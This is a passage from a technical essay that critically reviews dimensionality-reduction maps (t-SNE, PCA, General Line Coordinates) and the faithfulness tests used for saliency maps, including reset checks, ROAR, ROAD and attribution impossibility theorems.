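t-SNE concentrates on neighbours instead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, describe the procedure. The software first converts the distances d from each case i into probabilities:

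p(j given i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here k runs over all the other cases. If there are only two, at distances of 1 and 3, and σᵢ is 1, the nearer one gets a probability of 98% and the other 2%. The user chooses the "perplexity", which is roughly the number of neighbours each case should have, and the software adjusts σᵢ for each case to match.

The software averages the probabilities for the two directions of each pair and rescales them to get pᵢⱼ. It computes similar probabilities qᵢⱼ from the distances on the map, using a curve that falls off more slowly, and moves the points step by step to reduce this sum:

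Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Separating two close neighbours adds much more to the sum than placing two distant cases side by side. t-SNE can work much better than PCA. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) applies both methods to ten clusters that are all equally far apart. t-SNE does well, but PCA does badly because the clusters differ along nine equally important directions and it can keep only two.

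### Distances, densities and outliers

The probabilities depend only on the *differences* between squared distances. In the example above, the squared distances are 1 and 9, so one neighbour is three times as far away as the other. If we add 100 to both squared distances, the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. One neighbour is now only 4% further away than the other, but t-SNE still gives probabilities of 98% and 2%.

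Bergam and colleagues used this to prove that nobody can read the strength of clusters from a t-SNE map. They started with measurements of 2,638 cells and made an "impostor" dataset with almost no separation between the clusters. The t-SNE maps of the two datasets were practically indistinguishable. The impostor kept the order of each cell's neighbours, so the clusters on its map had some basis in the data, but they were far weaker than they looked.

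Density is unreliable because σᵢ adapts to each case. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another, the software can use a σ ten times as large for its cases, and the two clusters may look equally dense on the map. Distances between clusters are also unreliable. *scBubbletree* compares distances on t-SNE maps of more than 1.3 million mouse brain cells with distances in a 20-dimensional version of the data. Pairs of cells equally far apart on the map were at widely varying distances in the 20 dimensions.

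Outliers are a problem for t-SNE because the probabilities for each case must add up to 1, so even a very isolated case gets neighbours. Bergam and colleagues proved that on a map of a large dataset, the gap between one point and all the others cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 map units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart.

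t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. They then added one point at the average of all the others. This point was the nearest neighbour of most of the data, and t-SNE no longer showed the two clusters. They also added such points to a language model's hidden activations for 2,225 BBC articles on five topics. Adding 220 points halved a standard measure of how well the map separated the topics, but adding 1,100 distant outliers instead did not lower it. These are deliberate attacks, but *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) reports many ordinary datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show, whatever settings the researchers tried.

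The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning, because rotating the map gives an equally good solution. A PCA axis has a formula, but Kovalerchuk and colleagues object that it has no direct interpretation when the variables are of different kinds. The axis also changes with the units, as the courier's coefficients did.

Biologists disagree about whether the maps are worth using. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, concluded that distortion makes them counterproductive for exploring data on cells. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that that conclusion relied on inadequate measures of quality. They accept that t-SNE doesn't preserve distances, but found that it can preserve neighbourhoods and known classes well enough to be useful. The reply seems right about neighbourhoods, but it doesn't justify any of the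 readings above. A reasonable use of a t-SNE map is to find groups worth checking in the original data.

### Do ten points need 1,900 dimensions?

Kovalerchuk and colleagues have a more general argument against turning cases into points, based on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984. In the form they give, it says that for any m points and any error ε between 0 and 1, if

k > 8 ln(m) / ε²

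then some linear map f to k dimensions satisfies, for every pair of points u and v:

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

In other words, no squared distance changes by more than the fraction ε. Kovalerchuk and colleagues conclude that keeping distance errors within about 30% takes over 1,900 dimensions for just ten arbitrary points, and over 4,500 for 300 points. Neither number is right:

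| Points | Their figure | Their formula, ε = 0.3 | Their formula, ε = 0.1 | Enough to keep every distance exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Over 1,900 | 205 | 1,843 | 9 |
| 300 | Over 4,500 | 508 | 4,564 | 299 |

Their figures seem to be for an error of 10%, not 30%. For ten points, a slightly different formula in scikit-learn's *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss bound for embedding with random projections* gives 1,974 dimensions at 10% error and 256 at 30%.

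The more serious mistake is to treat a sufficient number of dimensions as a necessary one. The lemma guarantees that a good map exists if k is large enough, but it doesn't rule out a good map with a smaller k. For example, given ten points, we can draw an arrow from one of them to each of the other nine. Nine arrows span at most nine dimensions, so all ten points fit in a nine-dimensional space with their distances unchanged. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) makes almost the same observation just before introducing the lemma.

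The formula gives such large numbers because the usual proof projects the points onto a *random* subspace, chosen independently of them, and k has to be large enough for this to work for every pair at once. In *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, Rojo and Nguyen (2010) used a better proof to reduce the required k by at least 13% and sometimes by 30%, so the earlier number was not necessary.

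In the other direction, Larsen and Nelson (2016) proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* that some sets of m points do need a number of dimensions proportional to ln(m)/ε², even if the map can bend and stretch. But the theorem applies only to specially constructed sets and does not specify the constant of proportionality. It also requires ε to be above roughly 1/√m, which is 0.32 for ten points, so it does not cover an error of 30% in that case.

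### What a plane has no room for

Kovalerchuk and colleagues are still right that a plane can't preserve all distances, and they give a better reason before the lemma. A cube has 8 corners, while its ten-dimensional counterpart has 1,024, so high dimensions have much more room for points.

The simplest exact limit is on how many points can all be the same distance apart. Li and Mossel note that the maximum is d + 1 in d dimensions, so it is three in a plane. With four points, the best we can do is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides.

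We can also work out a limit for larger numbers of points. Suppose the two closest points on the map are 1 cm apart, and draw a disc 1 cm wide around every point. The discs can't overlap, so many points need a wide map. For n points, the largest distance must be at least √n − 1 times the smallest, whatever software draws the map. If ten cases are all equally different, some pair will look more than twice as far apart as another, and with 1,000 cases the ratio is more than 30.

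t-SNE has particular trouble with such data. Li and Mossel proved that for more than three equidistant cases, the solution with the lowest possible sum puts all of them on a single point. Actual software may stop at another solution, and tiny differences can decide which. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got strikingly different maps depending on the changes. Many high-dimensional datasets are close to equidistant, so this is a practical problem.

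Preserving only neighbourhoods is easier, but often still impossible. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) cites an older result about maps on which two points are within a fixed distance exactly when they are neighbours. For n points, almost all possible patterns of neighbours need at least n/15 dimensions, or 20 dimensions for 300 points. Most of these patterns look random, though, and real data usually have more structure. For example, a chain of cases in which each resembles only the ones next to it fits easily on a plane. Because some datasets have no good map, we have to check how well a map fits the data at hand.

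### Drawing a case as a line

Kovalerchuk and colleagues draw each case as a connected line instead of a point, using a family of methods they call General Line Coordinates (GLC). Every variable has its own axis, and the axes can point in any direction, so any number of them fit on a page. A reader who knows the axes can recover every original value from the line.

One member of the family, GLC-L, also works as a classifier. It gives each variable an angle, draws each value as a segment of that length and lays the segments end to end. Kovalerchuk and colleagues illustrate it with the case (1, 0.8, 1.2, 1). With angles of 60°, 0°, 120° and 90°, the line looks like this:

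| Variable | Length of segment | Angle | Movement to the right | Movement upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 0° | 0.80 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1.2 | 120° | −0.60 | 1.04 |
| x₄ | 1 | 90° | 0 | 1.00 |
| End of line | | | 0.70 | 2.91 |

The software then classifies the case only by how far to the right the line ends. If the boundary between the classes is at 0.5, this case belongs to class 1. In training, the software adjusts the angles so that, as far as possible, the lines of the two classes end on different sides of the boundary. Kovalerchuk and colleagues report that on a dataset of breast tumours with nine measurements each, only one malignant case ended up on the wrong side.

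The horizontal position of the end is a weighted sum, with the cosines of the angles as weights:

0.5x₁ + 1x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 0x₄ = 0.70

GLC-L is therefore a picture of a linear model, which uses only the sum of the variables even though the drawing shows them all. Kovalerchuk and colleagues object to such sums when the variables are of different kinds, so by their standard GLC-L offers at best a quasi-explanation in that case.

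The shape of the line can also mislead. If x₄ rises from 1 to 3, the line becomes much taller, but the class can't change because the segment for x₄ points straight up. Drawing the segments in a different order changes the line's shape but not where it ends.

The drawing is more useful for comparing two cases. Kovalerchuk and colleagues discuss a study that explained a classifier's mistakes by finding, for each misclassified case, a similar one that the classifier got right. The two cases overlapped on a t-SNE map, which hid how they differed. With GLC-L, a reader can see which segments differ. A table could also show the differences, and the original study included a chart of them.

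### From a weighted sum to a rule

Kovalerchuk and colleagues address the problem of the weighted sum by converting it into rules, as with the courier's parcels. The rules follow the model's sloping boundary in small steps. The software doesn't have to store them all, because it can find the rule that applies to a new case and show only that one.

For the case above, it could keep x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₃ between 1.1 and 1.3. The least favourable combination in these ranges is x₁ = 0.9 and x₃ = 1.3, which contributes 0.45 − 0.65 = −0.2 to the sum, so the sum exceeds 0.5 whenever x₂ is above 0.7. This gives the rule "if x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1, x₃ is between 1.1 and 1.3, and x₂ is above 0.7, the case belongs to class 1". The case has x₂ = 0.8, so the rule applies.

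The rule never contradicts the model, because it uses the least favourable combination. But it leaves some cases undecided when x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.7, because the class then depends on the exact values of x₁ and x₃. Narrower ranges would shrink this gap, but with nine variables, dividing eight of them into only five ranges each gives 390,625 combinations. Showing one rule at a time spares the user from reading them all, but nobody sees the whole model. Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest that users check the rules for a random selection of cases before they rely on the model.

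The conversion expresses the model's decision in domain terms, but not the reason for it. If an expert asks why the limit is 0.7, the only answer is still the weighted sum.

### The breast cancer rule

Shifted Paired Coordinates, another GLC method, uses pairs of variables instead of a weighted sum. It draws each pair as a point in its own small plot and connects the points. For example, the six values (3, 2, 1, 4, 2, 6) become a line through (3, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 6) in three neighbouring plots.

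When the researchers drew the breast tumour data this way, the lines overlapped so thickly that they couldn't see a pattern. They used an algorithm to search through pairings and find rectangles where most of the lines passing through belong to one class. The resulting rule puts a tumour in one class if its point for (x₈, x₉) lies inside one rectangle and its point for (x₆, x₇) lies outside two others. The rest go in the other class.

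This is the best example of what Kovalerchuk and colleagues want. The rule is faithful to the model because it is the whole model. It consists of limits on four measurements that a specialist already knows. A specialist could still ask why these rectangles predict cancer, so by the researchers' own definitions the rule is explainable but not yet explained.

They report an accuracy of 93.60% on *all* of the data. This includes tumours the algorithm used to choose the pairing and the rectangles, so the figure measures how well the rule fits known cases, not how well it would do with new patients. With only three rectangles, the rule probably hasn't memorised many individual tumours, and its accuracy on new cases from the same hospital might not be much lower, but only held-out cases could confirm this. The figure also combines missed cancers with false alarms, which are very different mistakes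 to a doctor.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues criticise the usual way of testing models, in which researchers split the data at random. The splits researchers try overlap and are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, so the resulting estimate can be biased. Kovalerchuk's group proposes using lossless pictures to choose the splits more carefully. This is a good argument for making tests harder, but it doesn't justify skipping them.

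### More cases and more variables

Overlapping lines can make a picture unreadable even when it keeps all the information. Kovalerchuk and colleagues concede that maps of points have much less of this problem. In one study, researchers avoided the overlap by giving each tumour its own GLC-L picture, and trained a convolutional network on the pictures. The network reached 97.22% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. This is stronger evidence of accuracy than the 93.60%, but the classifier is now a deep network, and someone would have to explain which features of the pictures it uses.

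For data with many variables, Kovalerchuk and colleagues recommend star-shaped drawings in which each corner shows two variables, which halves the number of corners. They report that people found patterns more easily in these drawings than in ordinary stars or parallel axes, with up to 192 variables. They give no error rates or numbers of participants, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

They also used GLC-L on handwritten digits, reducing 484 pixels to 249 values while accuracy fell only from 95.17% to 94.83%. The small loss is encouraging, but the weight on a single pixel does little to explain how a 3 differs from an 8.

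The time series example uses terms closer to those of the domain. To look for good times to trade, researchers drew arrows from one moment to the next on a plot of trading volume against a measure of price movement. They then searched for squares in which most arrows represented one kind of trade. A trader would understand both axes, although Kovalerchuk and colleagues report only that the strategy was profitable in simulation.

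Huber and colleagues later added non-linear versions of GLC-L and hyperblock rules, which give a range for each variable. *General Line Coordinates in 3D* (Martinez and Kovalerchuk, 2024) extends the family to three dimensions, so users can look for patterns from viewing positions that a flat drawing doesn't offer.

All of these methods mainly help people build a new model that they can read, and are less useful for understanding an existing deep network. We could draw a network's 1,024 hidden activations as a connected line without losing any information, but the drawing would still be a quasi-explanation because each axis would stand for a hidden unit. The axes would need to stand for concepts that people in the field have names for. Designers of concept bottleneck models try to build such concepts into the network itself.

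## Does a saliency map reflect what the model computes?

A correctly computed saliency map is always accurate about the specific property of the model that it measures. But viewers usually take a bright region to mean that the network relied on it, and researchers test this interpretation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) defines a faithful map as one that highlights every region with a substantial influence on the output, and no others.

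Nobody can check a saliency map against a known right answer. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that people who already knew what mattered to a network would not need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly, either by damaging the network to see whether the map changes or by damaging the highlighted part of the image to see whether the output changes.

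### Resetting the weights

If a map would look the same for a network that had learned nothing, it can't help anyone find a fault in a trained one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and computed a new map of the same photograph at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the correct labels.

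The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. The main failure was guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at every nonlinear step on the way back. This produces crisp outlines that many people find convincing. Its maps barely changed no matter how much of the network the researchers reset. The same was true of guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. For a network trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class.

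The maps that survived looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues explain the edges using a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends on the weights and on which nearby units are active. In a patch of clear sky, these units all behave alike, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the outline of a bird, the pattern of active units changes and the gradient changes with it, so the outline appears in the map even when the weights are random.

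Integrated gradients, and the simpler product of gradient and input, gave mixed results. The shape of the bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers reset several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when they kept the signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they reset the top layers.

The spike detector shows how this can happen. For the signal (0.2, 1.0, 0.4), the contributions are (−0.8, 5.0, −1.6). If random weights give a gradient of (3, −2, 1), the contributions become (0.6, −2.0, 0.4). In a map of absolute values, the middle sample is the brightest in both cases, mostly because it is the largest number in the signal. A signed map would show that the middle sample has changed from strong evidence for a spike to evidence against one.

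Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much the input itself adds. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the change from the baseline. After a reset, the maps without this multiplication were only about half as similar to the originals as the maps with it. However, without the multiplication, the numbers no longer add up to the change in the output.

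They also found that text gave different results from images. In a model that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, both versions changed after a reset. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers added up the attributions over the list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values largely cancelled, leaving little of the input's own pattern, so a method that fails on photographs may pass on sentences.

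### When a map should stay the same

A map may also stay the same for a good reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a photograph of a handwritten digit contains nothing of interest except the digit. A random network will respond to the digit because the strokes are there, and a trained network should too, so similar maps from the two networks could both be right.

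They designed tasks in which the right map would differ from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the altered images. In another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy, and so knew which object each network had to use. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. The same happened with pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label.

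This shows that guided backpropagation maps depend at least partly on what a network has learned. For ordinary photographs, though, a developer would still get much the same map from a broken network as from a working one. Yona and Greenfeld also compared the maps mainly by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, although a map that highlights a rectangle is hard to mistake for one that highlights a digit. Their more general worry is that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass the modified check, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

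A different objection, from *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022), concerns the order in which researchers reset the layers. It starts from two tests that disagree. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly when researchers reset the network from the top. But Binder and colleagues also used blurred patches to cover the parts of 1,000 photographs that each method ranked highest. In that test, guided backpropagation and LRP were substantially better than the gradient and integrated gradients at finding the parts that lowered the model's score when covered.

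Part of their explanation is that resetting the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the reset. Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the next layer has random weights. By their theorem, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's has at most about a 3% chance of being larger.

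Many networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers reset one layer of a network with these connections, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with those from before the reset. The network was still computing much the same thing, so a saliency map that changed completely would have been wrong.

Noise causes the opposite problem. Maps score better on the check when they are dissimilar, and two maps of random speckle are very dissimilar. Structural similarity, a common measure, depends on how the brightness of two patches varies together, and independent noise patches don't vary together. Gradient maps are often speckled, so they may score well partly for that reason.

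Most of this team also helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in disputing a test that ranked it low. Their arguments don't depend on that, and the point about skip connections is easy to verify. They recommend using the check only to find out whether resetting the network affects a map, since the size of the change isn't a valid basis for ranking methods that pass.

A failure is therefore a warning to investigate further. The map's appearance may come mostly from the image and the network's architecture, or the reset may have left the relevant part of the calculation intact. The failure may also depend on how the software compares the maps. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the map values.

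Passing the reset test establishes very little. If we used a network's weights to seed a random number generator and coloured the pixels with its output, the picture would change completely whenever the weights were reset. It would pass the test but contain no information about how the network uses the image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far in taking low similarity between the maps before and after a reset to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

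### Deletion and insertion

Perturbation tests change the image and keep the network fixed. For a deletion curve, the software removes patches of the image, from most to least important according to the map, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For an insertion curve, the software starts with an empty image and adds the most important patches first, and a larger area is better.

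Suppose an image has four patches, and the network gives the image's class a probability of 0.9. If we remove the patches in the order given by one map, the probability falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the curve is 0.30. With another map's order, it falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the area is 0.58. The first map scores better on the deletion test because its area is smaller.

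This is closer to what viewers want to know than a reset is, because it concerns the trained network. But software can't remove pixels from an image without replacing them, usually with black, grey or the average colour. The result is an off-distribution input, with flat blocks and sharp borders that no training image contained. Training didn't determine how the network should respond to such an image, so its output may change because of the blocks rather than what they cover. On a chest X-ray, a black patch could look like air where there should be lung tissue, rather than like missing information.

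Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently contained most of the information needed to recognise the object, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

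### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is a benchmark called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They compute a map for every training and test image and replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then train new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the maps have found the informative pixels, the new networks should have low accuracy. They trained five networks for each setting and compared 18 versions of the maps on three collections of photographs, which required 540 altered datasets.

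The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients were no better than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, was worse than a single map, although it takes more computation. Two of its variants did much better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other uses their variance.

These results were damaging for widely used methods, but they only partly address whether a map reflects what the model computes, because they come from new networks rather than the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues concede this and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Their own artificial example shows how the inputs that are informative to a new network can differ from those that are informative to the original.

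The example has 16 variables. Four contain a signal that determines the class, and all 16 contain the same strong noise. The researchers tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 pure-noise variables at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these variables. In their view, this drop makes a bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

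But the original model probably did use those 12 variables. Suppose one variable is signal plus noise, 2 + 5 = 7, and another is the noise alone, 5. A good model subtracts the second from the first and gets 2. If we set the second variable to zero, the model outputs 7 instead of 2. The noise variable contains no information about the class, yet the model depends on it. In the example with 16 variables, the fitted linear model generally gives the noise variables some weight for the same reason. A retrained model doesn't need those 12 because it can cancel the noise using the four that remain. ROAR therefore tests whether a map shows where the information is in the *data*, while faithfulness depends on how the original model uses the data.

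Redundancy is a problem here, as it is for occlusion, because a new network can learn to use whichever redundant part of the image remains. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal so that a sudden drop in accuracy can show when the last redundant part is gone.

ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced a method that did slightly worse on ROAR than Grad-CAM, but performed as well once its maps were smoothed. Song, Cha and Seo confirmed the pattern on three image datasets in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). They altered finished maps using procedures that relied on neither the network nor the data, and scores often improved. Such procedures can't add information about the network, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful map. ROAR probably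 favours blurry maps because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A new network can reconstruct a few scattered pixels from those around them, but not the middle of a large blank area.

### Filling the gap more carefully

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR, which is that the pattern of blanked pixels can reveal the answer. For example, a network might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, and ROAR blanks it out. The new network can read the answer from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays at 100% and the good map gets a very bad score.

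They express this with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing tells us about another. If C is the class, x′ the altered image and M the mask of removed pixels, then:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. On the right, the first term is the information the remaining pixels give about the class when the mask is known, the second is the information in the mask itself, and the third is the information the mask adds when the altered image is known. In the left-or-right task, the mask completely determines the class, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1 bit. If the blank area is visible, the mask adds nothing to the altered image, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. If the software could hide the blank area perfectly, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, as it should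 be.

Rong and colleagues' method, remove and debias (ROAD), replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, to try to hide the mask. The altered images are also more like ordinary photographs, and Rong and colleagues found that retraining then made little difference to the results. Skipping retraining reduces computation by up to 99%. It also means that the test uses the original network again, which seems the greater advantage. Rankings of saliency methods also became more consistent. With earlier procedures, a method could rank high when researchers removed the most important pixels first and low when they removed the least important first.

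ROAD reduces these problems but doesn't solve them. When it fills in a large area from the edges, the result is still an unnaturally smooth blob, and Song and colleagues found that ROAD is also biased toward blurry maps.

### A breast MRI test with four kinds of blank

Poolpol and colleagues show how much the choice of filler can matter in medicine. They used a vision transformer that classifies MRI scans of a breast as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and computed deletion curves for 116 test scans. They removed patches in four ways. Black and white patches had values far outside the range of any test scan. A gentler version used the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, made the transformer skip the patches altogether. These are some of the areas under the deletion curves, where lower is better:

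| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

All the maps are clearly better than a random order with attention masking, but with black patches they are about as good as random, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, is slightly worse. Someone who had used only black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was faithful. The scores for black patches are close to one third, the average for a three-class network that gives the same output for every scan. This suggests that a few black patches were enough to destroy the prediction, so their order hardly mattered.

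Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods also changes. Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights and gradients across layers, comes first with black patches, and Grad-CAM with white ones. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with random, because the differences between the two methods are small and their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, with the GMAR method scoring 0.412 with attention masking in one table and 0.445 in another.

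Comparisons between methods also have to account for what each method explains. Grad-CAM explains the model's score for one class, whereas a plain attention map is the same for every class. Averaging the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes worsened the evaluation score from 0.336 to 0.475, behind plain attention (0.407). Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from being given the class to explain.

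The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. The test is still valid, since a map can be faithful to a poor network, but the rankings may not hold for better ones. Attention masking seems the best of the four fillers, though it works only for transformers. It too may produce off-distribution inputs if the network wasn't trained with missing patches.

### A limit on complete and linear methods

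Experiments can only test the methods and networks that somebody tries. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about a whole family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP (attributions based on Shapley values). These methods all satisfy two conditions.

The first is completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the baseline is a set of inputs, the comparison uses their average output.

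A method is *linear* in their sense if it treats separate parts of a model separately. Suppose the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Then the attribution of each feature has to be the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns people who use an attribution to infer how the model behaves near the input. They might want to know whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature affects the output at all. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test with two possible verdicts. Its sensitivity is the proportion of models with the behaviour in question that it identifies, and its specificity is the proportion without it that it clears, each taken for the least favourable model. They prove that for any rule based only on a complete and linear attribution:

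specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule catches at least 80% of one group, we can't rely on it to clear more than 20% of the other. We would do just as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "yes" 80% of the time.

Suppose a model f has one feature with the value 1, the baseline is 0, and we want to know how the output changes as the feature varies between 0.9 and 1.1. Completeness forces the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). In this range, one model could equal x and another 2 − x. Both output 1 for our input, but raising the feature raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. Outside the range, we can bend both models so that they output −1 at the baseline, which makes both attributions 1 − (−1) = 2. A third model that is flat between 0.9 and 1.1 can have the same attribution. We therefore can't tell from the attribution whether raising the feature would raise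 the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

Linearity extends this to models with many features. We can use models that ignore every feature except one, and that feature then gets the same attribution as in the one-feature case. The proof also requires that the baseline lie partly outside the range of interest, and that the models be flexible enough to bend between the baseline and that range. A black image is usually far enough from a photograph to meet the first requirement, and neural networks normally meet the second.

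This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on models built to defeat the method. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is more general. They prove that, for a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the attribution differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained networks on eight real datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effect about as well as random guessing. The gradient and other local methods did better on simple tables of data, but on images no method was much better than chance.

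The result for images is less worrying than it sounds because each pixel was counted as a feature. Hardly anyone uses a heatmap to predict the effect of changing a single pixel, and a map that fails at this could still find an important region.

The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. Complete attributions can also still be true as comparisons with the baseline. In the example, the output is 2 higher than at the baseline, and an attribution of 2 correctly measures that difference. It would be a mistake, though, to read the 2 as the effect of changes near the input.

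Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task first and then query the model directly. For example, to find out whether an X-ray network uses the word "portable", a hospital could make copies of many scans with and without the word and compare the network's scores. This test doesn't require a saliency map, and its result is easy to state in domain terms. The edited scans still have to look realistic, or they will cause the same problem as black patches. Someone also has to suspect that the word matters before testing it, and a saliency map can help with that.

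### Rankings across retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim more broadly that when features are strongly correlated, such as a borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A *faithful* ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A *stable* ranking is the same for every retrained model. A *complete* ranking orders every pair without ties, which is quite different from what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by the word.

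The proof assumes that retraining can produce one model in which income has the higher attribution and another in which the debt ratio does. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore wrong about one of the models.

The argument is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order. The preprint supports this assumption with a survey in which 68% of 77 public datasets had unstable rankings. Its more precise predictions are less well supported. For a type of model built from many small decision trees, the theory predicts that with a correlation of 0.9, the favoured feature should appear in 5.26 times as many splits as the others. In the preprint's own simulations, the ratio ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending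 on tree depth.

A computer has checked more than 300 of the theorems and lemmas, which shows that they follow from the stated axioms but not that the axioms hold for real models. Caraker and colleagues describe themselves as independent researchers, and the work appears not to have gone through peer review. The earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, but Caraker and colleagues misdescribe it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

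The result matters less for saliency maps than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns the overall importance of features across many retrained models, whereas a saliency map explains one output of one model. Two networks can learn to use different parts of the same object, as Pazzani's two bird networks did, so faithful maps for them should differ. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over about 25 models. This gives a stable summary of what models of this kind tend to use, but it may not describe the model that a bank or a hospital actually runs.

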